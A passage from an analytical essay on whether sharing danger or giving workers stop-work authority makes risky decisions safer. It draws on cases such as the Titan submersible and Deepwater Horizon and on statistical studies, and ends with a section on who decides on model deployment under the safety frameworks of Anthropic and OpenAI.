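Concealment probably does not explain the whole decline. Wright (2021), in *The Political Economy of China's Dramatically Improved Coal Safety Record*, considers it almost certain that safety really improved. He gives government policy much of the credit for the speed of the improvement, alongside economic development and changes in the labor market. To credit the mine-leader rule, researchers would have to compare mines whose leaders really went down with similar mines whose leaders did not. But mines have had good reason to falsify the records of who went down, because the regulator checks them.

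### Admiral Rickover's sea trials

Admiral Hyman Rickover ran the US Navy's nuclear propulsion program from the late 1940s until 1982. No rule required him to share the danger, but by custom he went to sea on the first trials of nearly every nuclear submarine built in that time. On these trials, the crew takes a new submarine down to its test depth and runs it at full power.

No US naval reactor has melted down, and admirers often connect that record with Rickover's presence on board. But he also had unusual knowledge and authority. He oversaw the reactors' design, personally interviewed the officers who would run them and could reject a contractor's work. An official with those powers might have achieved the same record without going on board.

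Rickover's presence could even add to the danger. In 1981, aged 81, he was directing tests on the new submarine La Jolla when it briefly went out of control and sank deeper than planned. The Navy blamed his handling of the test. Creedy had much the same worry about Chinese managers.

The submarine Thresher sank during deep-diving tests in April 1963, after months of work in a shipyard. All 129 people on board died, including 17 civilians, some of them from that shipyard. In response, the Navy created SUBSAFE, a program that requires documented proof that the parts keeping water out of a submarine meet their specifications. The Navy has not lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine since.

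### The Titan submersible

Stockton Rush, the chief executive of OceanGate, shared more of the danger than the rule required of Chinese mine managers. His company took paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic, and he often piloted its submersible, the Titan, himself. On June 18, 2023, the hull imploded more than 3,300 meters down, killing Rush and the four people with him.

Deep-diving submersibles usually have a spherical hull of steel or titanium. The Titan's was a carbon-fiber cylinder with a titanium dome at each end, and OceanGate did not know how many dives the hull would survive. The company relied on acoustic sensors to detect damage and warn the pilot in time to surface. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169*, nobody had tested whether the warning would come early enough.

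David Lochridge, OceanGate's director of marine operations, inspected the first version of the Titan in January 2018 and objected to plans to test it with people inside. Rush called a meeting on January 19 and told the group that Lochridge's idea of the correct way to work was "fundamentally opposite of the approach that I want to take", according to a passage from the official inquiry reproduced in Aerossurance's *OceanGate Titan*. OceanGate then fired Lochridge.

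According to the US Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025), OceanGate sued Lochridge for sharing confidential information after he complained to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator. OSHA had a backlog and never started its investigation, and an email it sent to alert the Coast Guard did not arrive. Lochridge withdrew the complaint in December 2018 because he and his wife wanted the ordeal to end.

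That same month, Rush took the Titan down alone to 3,939 meters. In April 2019 he dived again with three other people. One of them, who owned a submarine, heard noises like gunshots from one part of the hull. He wrote to Rush that the material there might be breaking down, and asked what result would make Rush stop. Rush replied that he planned up to five more dives to collect more data.

An engineer's refusal then led OceanGate to replace the hull, which the danger to Rush himself had not done. That spring, Rush asked his director of engineering to approve an expedition to the Titanic. The director refused because the hull was flexing too much and the alarms pointed to serious damage, so Rush had to schedule more test dives instead. Before one of them, a pilot shone a flashlight behind the lining and found a crack about four feet long. Rush wanted to grind it out and dive again within three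 weeks, but OceanGate eventually scrapped the hull and built another. The director later testified that the company had fired him that year.

The second hull also showed warning signs. In July 2022, passengers heard a loud bang as the Titan came up from the Titanic, and afterwards the sensors showed the hull responding differently to pressure. OceanGate had the data but did not analyze it properly. It sent home a contractor who had raised concerns about the bang, then left the Titan outdoors through most of a Canadian winter.

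By 2023 OceanGate's post of director of engineering was vacant. The company's safety manual let the mission director cancel a dive, but Rush had a record of overruling mission directors. The Coast Guard found that he had also sidelined the board of directors.

Money may have influenced Rush, because he had lent OceanGate large sums to keep it going and the company needed a working submersible to attract investors. But people do not usually board a vessel they expect to implode in order to protect an investment. Rush had said many times that the sensors would give ample warning, and if he believed this, he would not have thought diving very dangerous. The Coast Guard found that he misled passengers about how thoroughly the company had tested the hull. Still, he seems to have been about as willing to risk his own life as theirs, which suggests that he was mistaken about the danger more than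 indifferent to it.

A commentary in China's Nanfang Daily, quoted by Claims Journal, argued that mine bosses who were confident in their mines would be happy to go down them. By that logic, leaders who share the danger give others useful evidence of their confidence. Rush's presence on the Titan gave passengers good reason to think he trusted the hull, but it didn't show that the hull was safe.

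### Refusing work and stopping it

The other remedy leaves the decision-makers where they are and gives authority to the people exposed to the risk. Its weaker form is a right to refuse, which lets workers keep themselves out of danger, though the job may go on without them. Stop-work authority is stronger because it lets a worker halt the job for everyone.

US workers have only a narrow right to refuse dangerous work. OSHA's regulation protects workers who refuse in good faith if a reasonable person would see a real danger of death or serious injury and there is no time to call an inspector. Where possible, they must first ask the employer to fix the problem. The Supreme Court upheld the regulation in *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980). Two maintenance workers in Ohio had refused to walk on a wire screen 20 feet above a factory floor, less than two weeks after a colleague had fallen through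 it and died. Whirlpool sent them home without pay for the rest of the shift and put reprimands in their files. The court held that an employer may not punish such a refusal, but it noted that the regulation does not require employers to pay workers who refuse.

Under Ontario's law, a worker who refuses a job they think is dangerous tells the supervisor, who must investigate with a worker representative present. If the worker still thinks the job is dangerous, a government inspector decides. Meanwhile, the employer can give the job to someone else, but must tell that person about the refusal and the reasons for it. Sweden goes further and lets a safety representative halt dangerous work until an inspector rules on it. The representative is not liable for the cost of the delay.

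Stop-work authority more often comes from company policy, although US reactor operators have long had something similar over their own reactors. One weakness is that everyone knows which worker caused the loss if a stop was unnecessary, but nobody can be sure that a justified stop prevented an accident. On a rig that costs $1 million a day, stopping for an hour costs about $42,000.

Fear of losing a job can keep workers from stopping dangerous work. On April 5, 2010, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Alice Peters, whose son-in-law Dean Jones was a foreman there, told a House committee that Jones had worried about the ventilation and that managers had threatened to fire him if he stopped production because of it. He needed the health insurance for a son with cystic fibrosis. US law protects miners who refuse dangerous work in good faith, but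 Jones kept working and died in the explosion.

### Deepwater Horizon

Fifteen days later, on April 20, the Deepwater Horizon exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 of the 126 people on board. BP owned most of the well and was in charge of drilling it, and Transocean owned the rig and employed most of the crew. Both companies' policies allowed anyone on board to stop a job that seemed unsafe.

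On the Deepwater Horizon, workers could stop the job and decision-makers shared the danger. Two BP supervisors on the rig, Donald Vidrine and Robert Kaluza, had the final say on how the crew carried out the well plan. Four managers from BP and Transocean were also visiting on the day of the blowout, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without a serious injury.

Before leaving the well, the crew had to check that the cement at the bottom was keeping oil and gas out. *Deep Water* (2011), the report of the presidential commission on the spill, describes the test. The crew lowered the pressure in the well, as would happen when they replaced the heavy drilling mud with seawater. They let the pressure in the drill pipe fall to zero, then closed the pipe. If the cement was holding, the pressure should have stayed at zero. They tried this repeatedly, and each time the pressure rose, finally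 reaching 1,400 pounds per square inch.

They then repeated the test on a narrower pipe, the kill line, where the pressure stayed at zero for half an hour. The two pipes led to the same well, so they should have shown the same pressure. According to survivors, Jason Anderson, a senior member of the drilling crew, said the reading on the drill pipe came from a "bladder effect", in which heavy mud pressed down on a rubber seal. BP's supervisors accepted this and agreed at about 8 p.m. that the well had passed. Every industry expert the commission consulted rejected Anderson's explanation.

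The commission found several reasons for the mistake. Neither BP nor Transocean had a standard procedure for the test, and government rules did not require one. The crew had no formal training in how to read the result. They believed the cement job had gone well, so they may have been looking for a reason why the reading was wrong. Kaluza had been on the rig for only four days. Four months earlier, another Transocean crew had nearly lost control of a well in the North Sea after a similar test, but the company had not passed the lesson on to the Deepwater Horizon crew.

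People with more authority had a chance to step in. The visiting managers walked through the drilling cabin during the test, and one of them could tell the crew were having difficulty. Two senior Transocean men stayed behind to help, and the tour moved on. Shortly before 9 p.m., Vidrine mentioned the readings on the phone to a BP engineer in Houston. The engineer later said he had replied that a properly arranged test could not show pressure on one pipe and none on the other. Vidrine told him the test had succeeded, and the work went on until gas reached the rig and ignited at 9:49.

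Time and money probably had some influence. The well was weeks behind schedule, and the commission noted that many of the decisions that increased the danger also saved the companies time. Fear may also have mattered. In a survey Transocean had commissioned a few weeks earlier, 46% of the crew members questioned thought some colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe conditions.

Neither explains the test very well, though. The crew discussed the strange reading for hours, ran the test again and convinced themselves that the cause was harmless, rather than seeing a danger and keeping quiet about it. Anderson died in the explosion, so if the survivors' account is right, the explanation came from a man whose own life depended on its being correct.

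The federal offshore regulator concluded in September 2011 that the Deepwater Horizon crew's failure to stop work had contributed to the blowout. In 2013 it made stop-work authority compulsory on US offshore rigs. The crew already had that authority, so the rule would have helped them only if it had also made them better at recognizing when to use it.

### Unions and safety representatives in coal mines

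Authority to stop work may be more useful when someone backs the worker who uses it. At unionized US coal mines, a safety committee of miners makes its own inspections and accompanies government inspectors on theirs. Under the union's main contract with the mining companies, the committee can shut down a hazardous part of the mine in extreme cases.

Morantz (2013), in *Coal Mine Safety*, tested whether unionized coal mines were safer. She studied underground mines producing bituminous coal, the most common kind, from 1993 to 2010. Using quarterly injury reports from the federal mine regulator, she compared unionized mines with non-unionized ones that were similar in the thickness of their coal beds, how they extracted the coal and whether they belonged to a larger company.

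Unionized mines had 14 to 32% fewer traumatic injuries and 29 to 83% fewer deaths than comparable non-unionized mines. The estimate for deaths is less precise because deaths are rare. The difference was larger at big mines.

Earlier studies, mostly of the 1970s, had found no safety benefit from unions, and some had found more injuries at unionized mines. Morantz also found more injuries at unionized mines when she counted every kind. She attributes this to differences in how unionized and nonunion mines report injuries. A manager can persuade a miner not to report a sprained back, but a crushed hand or a death is much harder to hide, so she trusted the figures for serious injuries more.

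These results are the best statistical evidence here that workers who face a danger can make their own work safer, but they don't show how much of the effect comes from the power to stop a job. Unions also train miners, press for more inspections and make it harder to fire people. Unionized mines may also have differed from the others in unrecorded ways. Miners keep the protection only while they have a union, and the unionized share of mines fell from almost 20% in 1993 to below 10% in 2010, according to In These Times' *When Unions Save Lives*.

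*Unions, Safety Committees and Workplace Injuries* (1995), by Barry Reilly, Pierella Paci and Peter Holl, looked more directly at safety representatives, using a 1990 national survey of British workplaces to compare injury rates in manufacturing. Workplaces with a joint committee that dealt only with health and safety, and whose worker members were all chosen by unions, had 5.7 fewer injuries per 1,000 employees than workplaces where management alone decided on safety. However, companies that already care about safety may be more willing to set up such committees, which could explain some of the difference. In her review of research across industries, Morantz also notes that most studies have found no statistically significant link between unions and fewer accidents.

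Coal miners in Queensland, Australia, elect safety representatives who can halt operations, and their union appoints a few full-time representatives with similar powers. David Walters and colleagues (2016) examined the representatives' own records going back to 1990 and found that representatives mostly used their strongest powers against hazards that could kill people. Employers sometimes worry that workers will stop production to gain leverage in pay disputes, but the study found little sign of abuse.

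### When each remedy worked

None of these cases shows on its own that a decision-maker became more careful because of personal danger. Rickover comes closest, but he would have been a demanding inspector anyway. Danger can have an effect only if the person exposed to it actually makes the decisions. Guangxi's managers evaded the rule by changing who counted as a leader, and others lied about where they had been. Rush's case is more troubling because he evaded nothing, so a stricter rule about who must be on board would not have changed it.

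Giving workers the authority to stop a job has a better record than having decision-makers share the danger, mainly where managers could not easily punish workers for using it. OceanGate's director of engineering was able to stop an expedition because Rush wanted his approval, but a company can avoid needing such approval by firing the person or leaving the post empty. A union safety committee is harder to remove. Threats can also make workers' authority useless without anyone formally taking it away, as seems to have happened at Upper Big Branch.

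Sharing the danger or being able to stop the job doesn't help people who have convinced themselves that there is no danger. Both the Titan and the Deepwater Horizon lacked a test result, agreed in advance, that would stop the work. The submarine owner who asked Rush what result would make him stop had identified this gap. If BP and Transocean had agreed beforehand that any pressure on the drill pipe meant a failed test, nobody on the rig would have needed courage to stop the job, and the theory that a "bladder effect" caused the pressure would not have been enough to restart it.

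## Statistical studies and experiments on decision-makers with more or less at stake

An accident happens only once, so nobody can know what NASA's managers would have decided about Challenger if they had been on the crew. Researchers can get closer to an answer by comparing many people who make the same kind of decision with the same authority, some of whom have more to lose because of chance or a change in the law. They have done this for members of Congress, manufacturers and bankers. In laboratories, they have also compared people choosing for themselves with people choosing for somebody else.

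### Members of Congress and the draft

McGuirk, Hilger and Miller (2023), in *No Kin in the Game*, studied how US senators and representatives voted on conscription during the two world wars, Korea and Vietnam. Because the United States drafted only men, legislators with a 22-year-old son were voting on whether the army could take their own child, while those with a 22-year-old daughter were not. Parents do not choose their children's sex, so the two groups should otherwise be much alike.

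McGuirk and colleagues found 248 votes on the draft between 1917 and 1974, and used newspaper reports to work out which side of each vote favored conscription. This was not always obvious. In 1917, for example, isolationists supported an amendment to let the president conscript 500,000 men if too few volunteered within 90 days, because the original bill would have drafted men without asking for volunteers first. The researchers could classify 140 of the votes. Their main analysis uses 103 of these and leaves out the 37 that would have changed the age limits. They found the ages of the legislators' children in census records, obituaries and official biographies.

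On average, 58% of legislators voted for conscription. Those with a draft-age son were 7 to 11 percentage points less likely to do so than those with a draft-age daughter. The researchers compared legislators who had the same number of sons and of children in total, because earlier research had found that having daughters makes legislators vote more liberally. They found a gap of about the same size between legislators from the president's party and other legislators.

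They then compared legislators whose only son was just below the draft's upper age limit with those whose only son was just above it. Support for conscription was 18.8 points higher when the son was too old for the draft. Among legislators with only one daughter, support was the same whether the daughter was just below or just above the limit.

The strongest evidence comes from following the same legislators over time. From a year before their youngest son became too old to be drafted to a year after, their likelihood of voting for conscription rose by 12.7 percentage points relative to legislators whose daughters passed the same age. Their support had not been rising in earlier years.

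This recovery rules out several other explanations. A legislator who had always opposed war, or who had learned more about the draft, would not change sides on a son's birthday. A worried parent might read about conditions at the front and decide that conscription was wrong for every family, but would still know this after the son was safe, so the opposition should have lasted or at least faded slowly. McGuirk told Tufts Now that a politician's ideology was unlikely to change over such a short period, whereas what the politician personally stood to lose from war certainly did.

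Accident inquiries can rarely separate personal danger from better information, as Masao Yoshida's move from Tokyo to Fukushima Daiichi showed.

The study has some weaknesses. The estimate for the first year after a son aged out is imprecise, though the estimate for the third year is about the same size and more precise. The main analysis also counts sons up to four years too young for the draft, which produced larger effects than counting fewer or more years. Including them makes sense because wartime drafts lasted 4.6 years on average, so a 15-year-old might well have reached draft age before the war ended. Some of the daughters, however, had husbands who could be drafted, which would make the gap between the groups look smaller than it was.

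Legislators with draft-age sons voted like other legislators on matters unrelated to the draft, so they were responding to something about conscription itself and had not become more dovish in general.

The danger, however, was to the legislator's son rather than the legislator, and it was fairly small. McGuirk and colleagues estimate that about 1.2% of those who served died, equivalent to 0.2% of the men who registered for the draft. Legislators also wanted to avoid the trouble of getting a son into the National Guard or using up political favors to keep him at home.

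Legislators with draft-age sons still voted for the draft 56% of the time, before any statistical adjustment, compared with 63% for those with draft-age daughters and no draft-age sons. But the researchers estimate that if every legislator had had a draft-age son, supporters of conscription would have lost 30 of the 88 votes they won, including a 1970 Senate vote on effectively ending the draft.

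Legislators with draft-age sons did not necessarily make better decisions. During the First World War, when conscription was popular, they were less likely to win re-election. If the voters were right about that war, these legislators were too cautious, like an operator who accepts less risk than society would.

### Pollution near a chief executive's birthplace

*CEO Hometown Preference in Corporate Environmental Policies* compares manufacturing plants in the United States under the same chief executive and reports that pollution was about 30% lower at those near the chief executive's hometown.

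An earlier draft, *CEO Hometown Favoritism in Corporate Environmental Policies*, put the difference at about 20%. Its data come from the Toxic Release Inventory, a government database to which plants must report releases of hazardous chemicals, and cover 6,120 plants belonging to 485 companies between 1992 and 2019. The draft compares plants that belonged to the same company in the same year, and allows for differences between states and between industries.

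The plants near chief executives' hometowns had about 10% more employees and sales than the company's other plants, so lower production does not explain why they polluted less. They had introduced more measures to avoid creating waste, such as changing materials or processes, and they recycled more of the waste they created.

Another possible explanation is that companies choose chief executives to suit their plants. A company in trouble with regulators in California might clean up its plants there and also hire a Californian who knows the local politicians. To test this, the researchers looked at 155 companies where a change of chief executive gave at least one plant hometown status or took it away. When a plant lost that status, its emissions rose by about half compared with similar plants at the same company. When a plant gained it, emissions fell by a similar amount. A company might hire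 a local chief executive because it plans to clean up a plant, but it seems unlikely to replace one so that it can pollute more in that person's birthplace.

The researchers found reliable birthplace information for the chief executives of 709 of the 1,585 companies they started with, so the results may describe well-known executives better than obscure ones.

Personal danger does not convincingly explain the difference. The researchers defined a hometown as the place where the executive was born, and many executives must have left theirs decades earlier. They counted a plant as a hometown plant if it was in the state of birth or within 100 miles of the county of birth. By the state measure, a California plant near the Oregon border counts as local for someone born in San Diego. They also controlled for whether a plant was in the same state as the company's headquarters, which is where a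 chief executive is more likely to live now.

The draft suggests that executives feel attached to the place they come from and want people there to think well of them, which is a kind of reputational exposure. Some may also have parents or old friends nearby, and the danger to those people could matter to them, as it did for legislators with sons.

Whatever their motive, the chief executives had the authority and knowledge to reduce pollution, and did so more in some places than in others. The difference was largest at companies with poor environmental records overall. The researchers take this to mean that these executives understood the problem but did not want to pay to solve it everywhere.

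People living near hometown plants had better health as a result. Shareholders may have been worse off, since the difference was larger at companies with weak oversight of executives. It also shrank after a 2003 tax cut that brought the interests of executives who owned many shares closer to those of other shareholders. An executive who spends the company's money to protect one town may not be making good decisions about risk for everyone else.

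### Parent companies that no longer had to pay

Companies often own their plants through legally separate subsidiaries. If a subsidiary goes bankrupt and leaves polluted land behind, it may be unclear whether its parent company must pay for the cleanup. In the United States, a 1980 law known as Superfund makes the "owners or operators" of toxic sites liable for cleaning them up. Cleaning up a site on the government's priority list costs $43 million on average.

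For years, federal appeals courts disagreed about when a parent company was liable as the operator of a subsidiary's polluting facility. In some regions, a parent was liable if it controlled the subsidiary or could have done so. In others, it had to pay only in unusual cases such as fraud. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court ruled that a parent is liable as an operator only if it runs the facility itself. The ruling left parents with plants in the stricter regions with less to lose and changed little for parents elsewhere.

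Akey and Appel (2021) used this ruling to test whether liability affects how much companies pollute, in *The Limits of Limited Liability*. Their data cover the plants of 6,953 parent companies from 1994 to 2003. They compared plants in the two sets of regions before and after the ruling, and in their main analysis they compared plants with the same parent. They focused on chemicals released into the ground because Superfund mostly deals with polluted land.

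Compared with the other plants, plants whose parent company had gained protection increased their ground pollution by 5 to 9% and took 15 to 17% fewer steps, such as modifying equipment, to reduce waste from production. Their output and employment did not clearly change, so the companies were taking less care rather than simply producing more. Releases of chemicals known to harm people rose about as much as releases of other chemicals.

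Shavell's theory of companies that cannot pay would predict this. The increase was concentrated among subsidiaries in poor financial health, where the parent's liability matters most, because a healthy subsidiary pays for its own cleanup. Akey and Appel found no increase at plants without a parent company, which makes it unlikely that something else happening in those regions at the same time caused the increase. The result also held when they left out each court region in turn.

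The average percentage change is hard to interpret because in nearly 85% of the records, a plant released none of the chemical in question into the ground. But ground pollution also rose among plants that had already been releasing chemicals into the ground before the ruling, which makes the finding more credible. Weaker enforcement might also account for part of the increase, since the government had less reason to pursue a nearly bankrupt subsidiary if it could not recover the money from the parent.

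The ruling changed only the parent companies' financial exposure, and that was enough to affect how much care they took. Workers and neighbors were as close to the pollution as before and in no less danger, and managers knew as much about the chemicals. Pollution increased more at companies whose pay plans rewarded executives more when the share price was volatile, which suggests that executives' own gains mattered too.

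### Bankers with more or less to lose

In nineteenth-century New England, bankers could lose personal wealth if their bank failed. Under traditional marriage law, this could include property their wives had brought to the marriage. New laws then protected wives' property from their husbands' creditors, but only for couples who married after the laws took effect. Two bankers in the same town could therefore have different amounts to lose because they had married at different times.

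*For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) compares the banks these men ran between 1867 and 1880. Banks whose managers had married after the change borrowed more relative to their own capital, took longer to admit losses, and made more risky and fraudulent loans. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878.

Age could explain the results, because men who married later were usually younger, and younger bankers may be more reckless or less experienced. Koudijs and colleagues found that the effects were largest for the bankers whose liability had fallen most, which youth alone would not explain. But men who married rich women may have been bolder than others to begin with.

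*Bank CEO incentives and the credit crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2011) compared how 95 US banks performed in the 2008 financial crisis. Banks whose chief executives had more money invested in the bank did no better, and there was some evidence that they did worse.

These executives had a lot to lose. At the end of 2006, the median chief executive held shares and options worth $35.6 million, and the median holding was about eight times annual pay. James Cayne of Bear Stearns held more than $1 billion, and Richard Fuld of Lehman Brothers held more than $900 million. Fahlenbrach and Stulz measured each executive's stake by how many dollars the executive would gain if the bank's share price rose by 1%. Between July 2007 and December 2008, shares returned 9.6 percentage points less at banks where this measure was one standard deviation higher. The result held when they left out the investment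 banks.

The chief executives did not sell their shares before the crash, and they lost large sums. Fahlenbrach and Stulz conclude that the executives had not expected the crisis and had taken risks they thought would benefit shareholders.

The rival view, which Bhagat and Bolton (2011) call the Managerial Incentives Hypothesis, is that pay plans rewarded executives for taking excessive risks at long-term shareholders' expense. The legal scholars Lucian Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Holger Spamann, for example, calculated that between 2000 and 2008 the top five executives at Bear Stearns took out about $1.4 billion in bonuses and share sales, and those at Lehman about $1 billion. An executive who has already taken out a large sum can lose the rest and still be rich. But after allowing for other differences between the 95 banks, Fahlenbrach and Stulz found no evidence that those paying larger cash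 bonuses did worse.

The result for large stakes is weaker evidence against the incentive argument than it appears, because a bigger shareholding increases an executive's share of both the gain and the loss. It may therefore hardly change which risks the executive accepts. The other studies changed what people could lose without giving them more to gain.

| Study | What some decision-makers had | Possible loss | Possible gain | How they compared with the others |
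|---|---|---|---|---|
| McGuirk and colleagues | A draft-age son | Larger | About the same | Voted for conscription less often |
| Akey and Appel | Liability for a subsidiary's cleanup | Larger | About the same | Polluted less |
| Koudijs and colleagues | Wife's property at risk | Larger | About the same | Ran safer banks |
| Fahlenbrach and Stulz | A larger stake in the bank | Larger | Larger | Did no better, and perhaps worse |

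Bank shareholders also bear only part of the loss when a bank fails. Depositors, the government's deposit insurance fund and the wider economy bear much of it. A chief executive whose interests match the shareholders' may therefore accept more risk than is good for society.

Chief executives' belief in their banks could explain why the banks whose chief executives were heavily invested did worse, rather than the same. Many of these executives held options they could have cashed in. Those who kept the most may have been the most confident, so a large stake may partly have been a sign of optimism. Stockton Rush, who dived in his own submersible, was a similar case. A simpler possibility is that the pattern is weaker than it seems. Fahlenbrach and Stulz found no reliable relationship when they used the percentage of the bank each chief executive owned instead of the amount of money at stake.

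### Choosing for yourself and for someone else

In a typical experiment, some people choose between $10 for certain and a 50% chance of $25 for themselves, and others make the same choice for a stranger. The researchers assign people to these groups at random, so differences in job, knowledge and character should even out, which they never quite do outside the laboratory.

Many experiments have compared the risks people take for themselves with the risks they take for others, and the results conflict. *Do Our Risk Preferences Change When We Make Decisions for Others?* (Eleonore Batteux, Eamonn Ferguson and Richard Tunney, 2019) combined 49 studies with 7,576 participants and found no overall difference. *Decision Making for Others Involving Risk* (Evan Polman and Kaiyang Wu, 2020) combined 71 papers with more than 14,000 observations and found that people took slightly more risk for others,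 by 0.105 standard deviations. With a difference that small, someone choosing for another person would take more risk than someone choosing for themselves about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

The two meta-analyses disagree less than they seem to, because an effect this small is easy to miss in a smaller set of studies. An average can also hide effects that point in opposite directions. Batteux and colleagues found that the result depended on the kind of decision:

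- In decisions about relationships, such as whether to ask someone out, people took more risk for others than for themselves.
- In medical decisions, they were more cautious for others.
- In decisions about money, it depended on whether people could gain or lose. When choosing for themselves, people tend to take a certain gain but gamble to avoid a certain loss. Both tendencies were weaker when they chose for someone else.

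Psychologists have suggested several reasons. People may feel less fear or excitement about an outcome that affects somebody else, which would fit the results for money. They may also choose what they think other people would approve of. Eric Stone and colleagues tested this idea in *I Can Take the Risk, but You Should Be Safe* (2013). Participants chose safer options for a friend than for themselves when physical safety was at stake, but bolder ones in questions about romance. This fits the idea, because most people admire courage in love but would blame someone who talked a friend into a dangerous climb.

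These results count against a simple version of the incentive argument, in which people are careless with other people's lives. When the risk was physical, participants were more careful with their friends than with themselves.

But most of these experiments leave out any gain to the decision-maker. A person who chooses for a stranger usually neither gains nor loses from the choice, so the incentive argument gives no basis for predicting what they will do. A plant's chief executive also escapes the danger, but earns a bonus if the plant keeps running.

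In *Risking Other People's Money* (2020), Ola Andersson, Håkan Holm, Jean-Robert Tyran and Erik Wengström had participants make risky choices with other people's money. Some participants could earn a bonus or do better than a rival by taking more risk. They responded to these incentives with little apparent concern for the people whose money it was, although some personality types held back more than others. Being safe from a loss may therefore do little harm unless the decision-maker also profits from the risk.

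### Doctors and their patients

In *Physicians Recommend Different Treatments for Patients Than They Would Choose for Themselves* (2011), Peter Ubel, Andrea Angott and Brian Zikmund-Fisher asked US primary care doctors to choose between treatments. Some doctors imagined that they were the patient, and others recommended a treatment to a patient.

In one scenario, the patient had colon cancer and could have either of two operations. Both cured 80% of patients without complications. With the first operation, the remaining 20% died. With the second, 16% died and 4% survived with a complication such as a colostomy or chronic diarrhea. Of the 242 doctors who answered, 37.8% chose the first operation for themselves, but only 24.5% recommended it to a patient.

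The other scenario, which 698 doctors answered, was a new strain of bird flu that killed 10% of the people who caught it. A treatment would halve the death rate from the flu, but it would kill 1% of patients itself and leave 4% permanently paralyzed. When choosing for themselves, 62.9% of doctors refused the treatment and accepted the higher risk of death. When advising a patient, 48.5% recommended refusing it.

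The doctors were more likely to choose the option with fewer deaths when someone else's life was at stake. Moral hazard would predict the opposite, though doctors answering a questionnaire earn nothing from their recommendations. The result fits Arrow's point that society expects physicians to put the patient's interests first.

In both scenarios, the total chance of either dying or suffering lasting harm from the treatment was the same for both options, 20% for the cancer and 10% for the flu, so the study does not quite show that doctors take fewer risks for patients than for themselves. The doctors were choosing between more deaths and more survivors with serious problems. Those who imagined themselves as the patient may have thought harder about living with paralysis, while those advising someone else may have thought that saving lives was easier to defend. A doctor whose patient dies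 without treatment may also feel less responsible than one whose treatment paralyzes somebody, but that would have pushed the recommendations in the other direction.

The patients were imaginary, and fewer than half of the doctors who received the questionnaires replied. But the differences are large enough to suggest that putting decision-makers in the position of the people at risk can change which outcome they try to avoid, without making them more cautious overall.

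### The decision-maker's own death

None of these studies involves people deciding whether to take a real risk of dying in a rare catastrophe. The doctors came closest to considering their own deaths, but they only imagined them, and the real danger in the legislators' case was to their sons.

An executive may not respond to personal danger as strongly as those legislators responded to danger to their sons. If a legislator valued a son's life at $10 million, a 0.2% chance of losing him would be an expected loss of $20,000. That could be enough to change a vote on the draft, because a legislator gains little personally from a single vote. An executive who expects $2 million if a plant keeps running would still be far ahead after subtracting $20,000. Personal danger might also have less effect because many parents would value a son's life at much more than $10 million, and probably more than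 their own.

Nobody in Congress doubted that soldiers die in wars, either. Newspapers printed the casualty lists, and some legislators lost sons. The danger of a rare catastrophe is much easier to dismiss, especially for a manager who has never seen one. Such a manager, like the shuttle managers, might not become much more careful even if they shared the danger.

Disasters are also too rare for researchers to compare how often they happen at plants whose managers live nearby and at plants whose managers do not. If each plant has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe each year, 50 plants would have about one every 20 years. Researchers would have to measure precautions instead, as Akey and Appel did when they counted steps to reduce waste. For example, researchers could check whether a plant spends more on safety after its manager moves nearby, provided the manager's pay and authority stay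 the same.

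## Company documents: who decides on deployment at frontier AI developers

To apply this evidence to frontier AI developers, we need to know who makes their decisions. Part of the answer is in the safety frameworks that each company writes for itself. California has required the largest developers to publish theirs since January 2026.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared the published frameworks of twelve companies in December 2025. It set passages on the same subject side by side, such as those on when a company would halt deployment and who inside it is accountable. The comparison shows what the companies have promised but not whether they keep their promises. Anthropic has since rewritten its framework.

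### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July. Under it, the company publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. Its own specialists assess the risks and draft the report, and other staff look for weaknesses in it. The draft and the criticism then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy. These two make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any resulting plans for development or deployment. The policy has no rule for resolving a disagreement between them. In 2024 Anthropic appointed Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, as the officer.

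Anthropic's board of directors and its Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the report and the decision afterwards. The Trust is a small group of people with no financial stake in the company, which designed it to eventually choose a majority of the directors. The Trust can therefore influence who runs the company, but it does not normally vote on a deployment.

The exception at Anthropic concerns the argument that a developer's own model adds little danger because other companies' models already create most of it. If this kind of reasoning plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead, both the board and the Trust must approve the Risk Report. Suppose five companies each run a model with an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is about 4.9%, and any one company that stopped would lower it only to 3.9%, so all five could use the argument to carry on.

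Anthropic makes the Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for interpreting the policy, so the officer may be the one who judges whether the argument played a major role, and therefore whether the officer's own decision needs approval. Risk Reports do not appear with every new model, so a model can be released between two reports.

The two decision-makers have had more discretion since February 2026. Before then, Anthropic was committed to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. It dropped this commitment on the grounds that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. For models that could automate AI research, it still promises to delay if necessary when it has a clear lead over everyone else, or when all competitors with such models have strong safety measures. Otherwise, the company weighs the risks against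 the benefits to the world and publishes its reasoning. The people who make this judgment also own shares in the company, so they gain financially from a decision to go ahead.

Version 3.4 also changed who can read unredacted Risk Reports. Anthropic had promised them to all staff with regular security clearance. It now promises them to at least 200 employees and gives the rest a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic says some information is too sensitive to share widely in a company growing so fast.

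Employees who suspect a breach of the policy can report it anonymously, either to the officer or to an executive who does not report to the officer. They can take complaints about the officer to a board member. In February 2026 the company added a way to ask informal questions about possible breaches, according to its version history (Anthropic, 2026). These channels are for breaches of the policy. An employee who thinks a decision followed the rules and was still too dangerous can criticize the draft report but, like Thiokol's engineers, has no vote.

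### OpenAI

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* separates advising on deployment from deciding on it. Staff test a model and report on its capabilities. If the model is capable enough to be dangerous, they write a second report on the safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, reads both reports and recommends what to do. "OpenAI Leadership", which means the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, then decides whether to deploy the model and accepts any remaining risk.

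Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair. Leadership can also decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". A member who kept recommending against releases could lose the position within a year.

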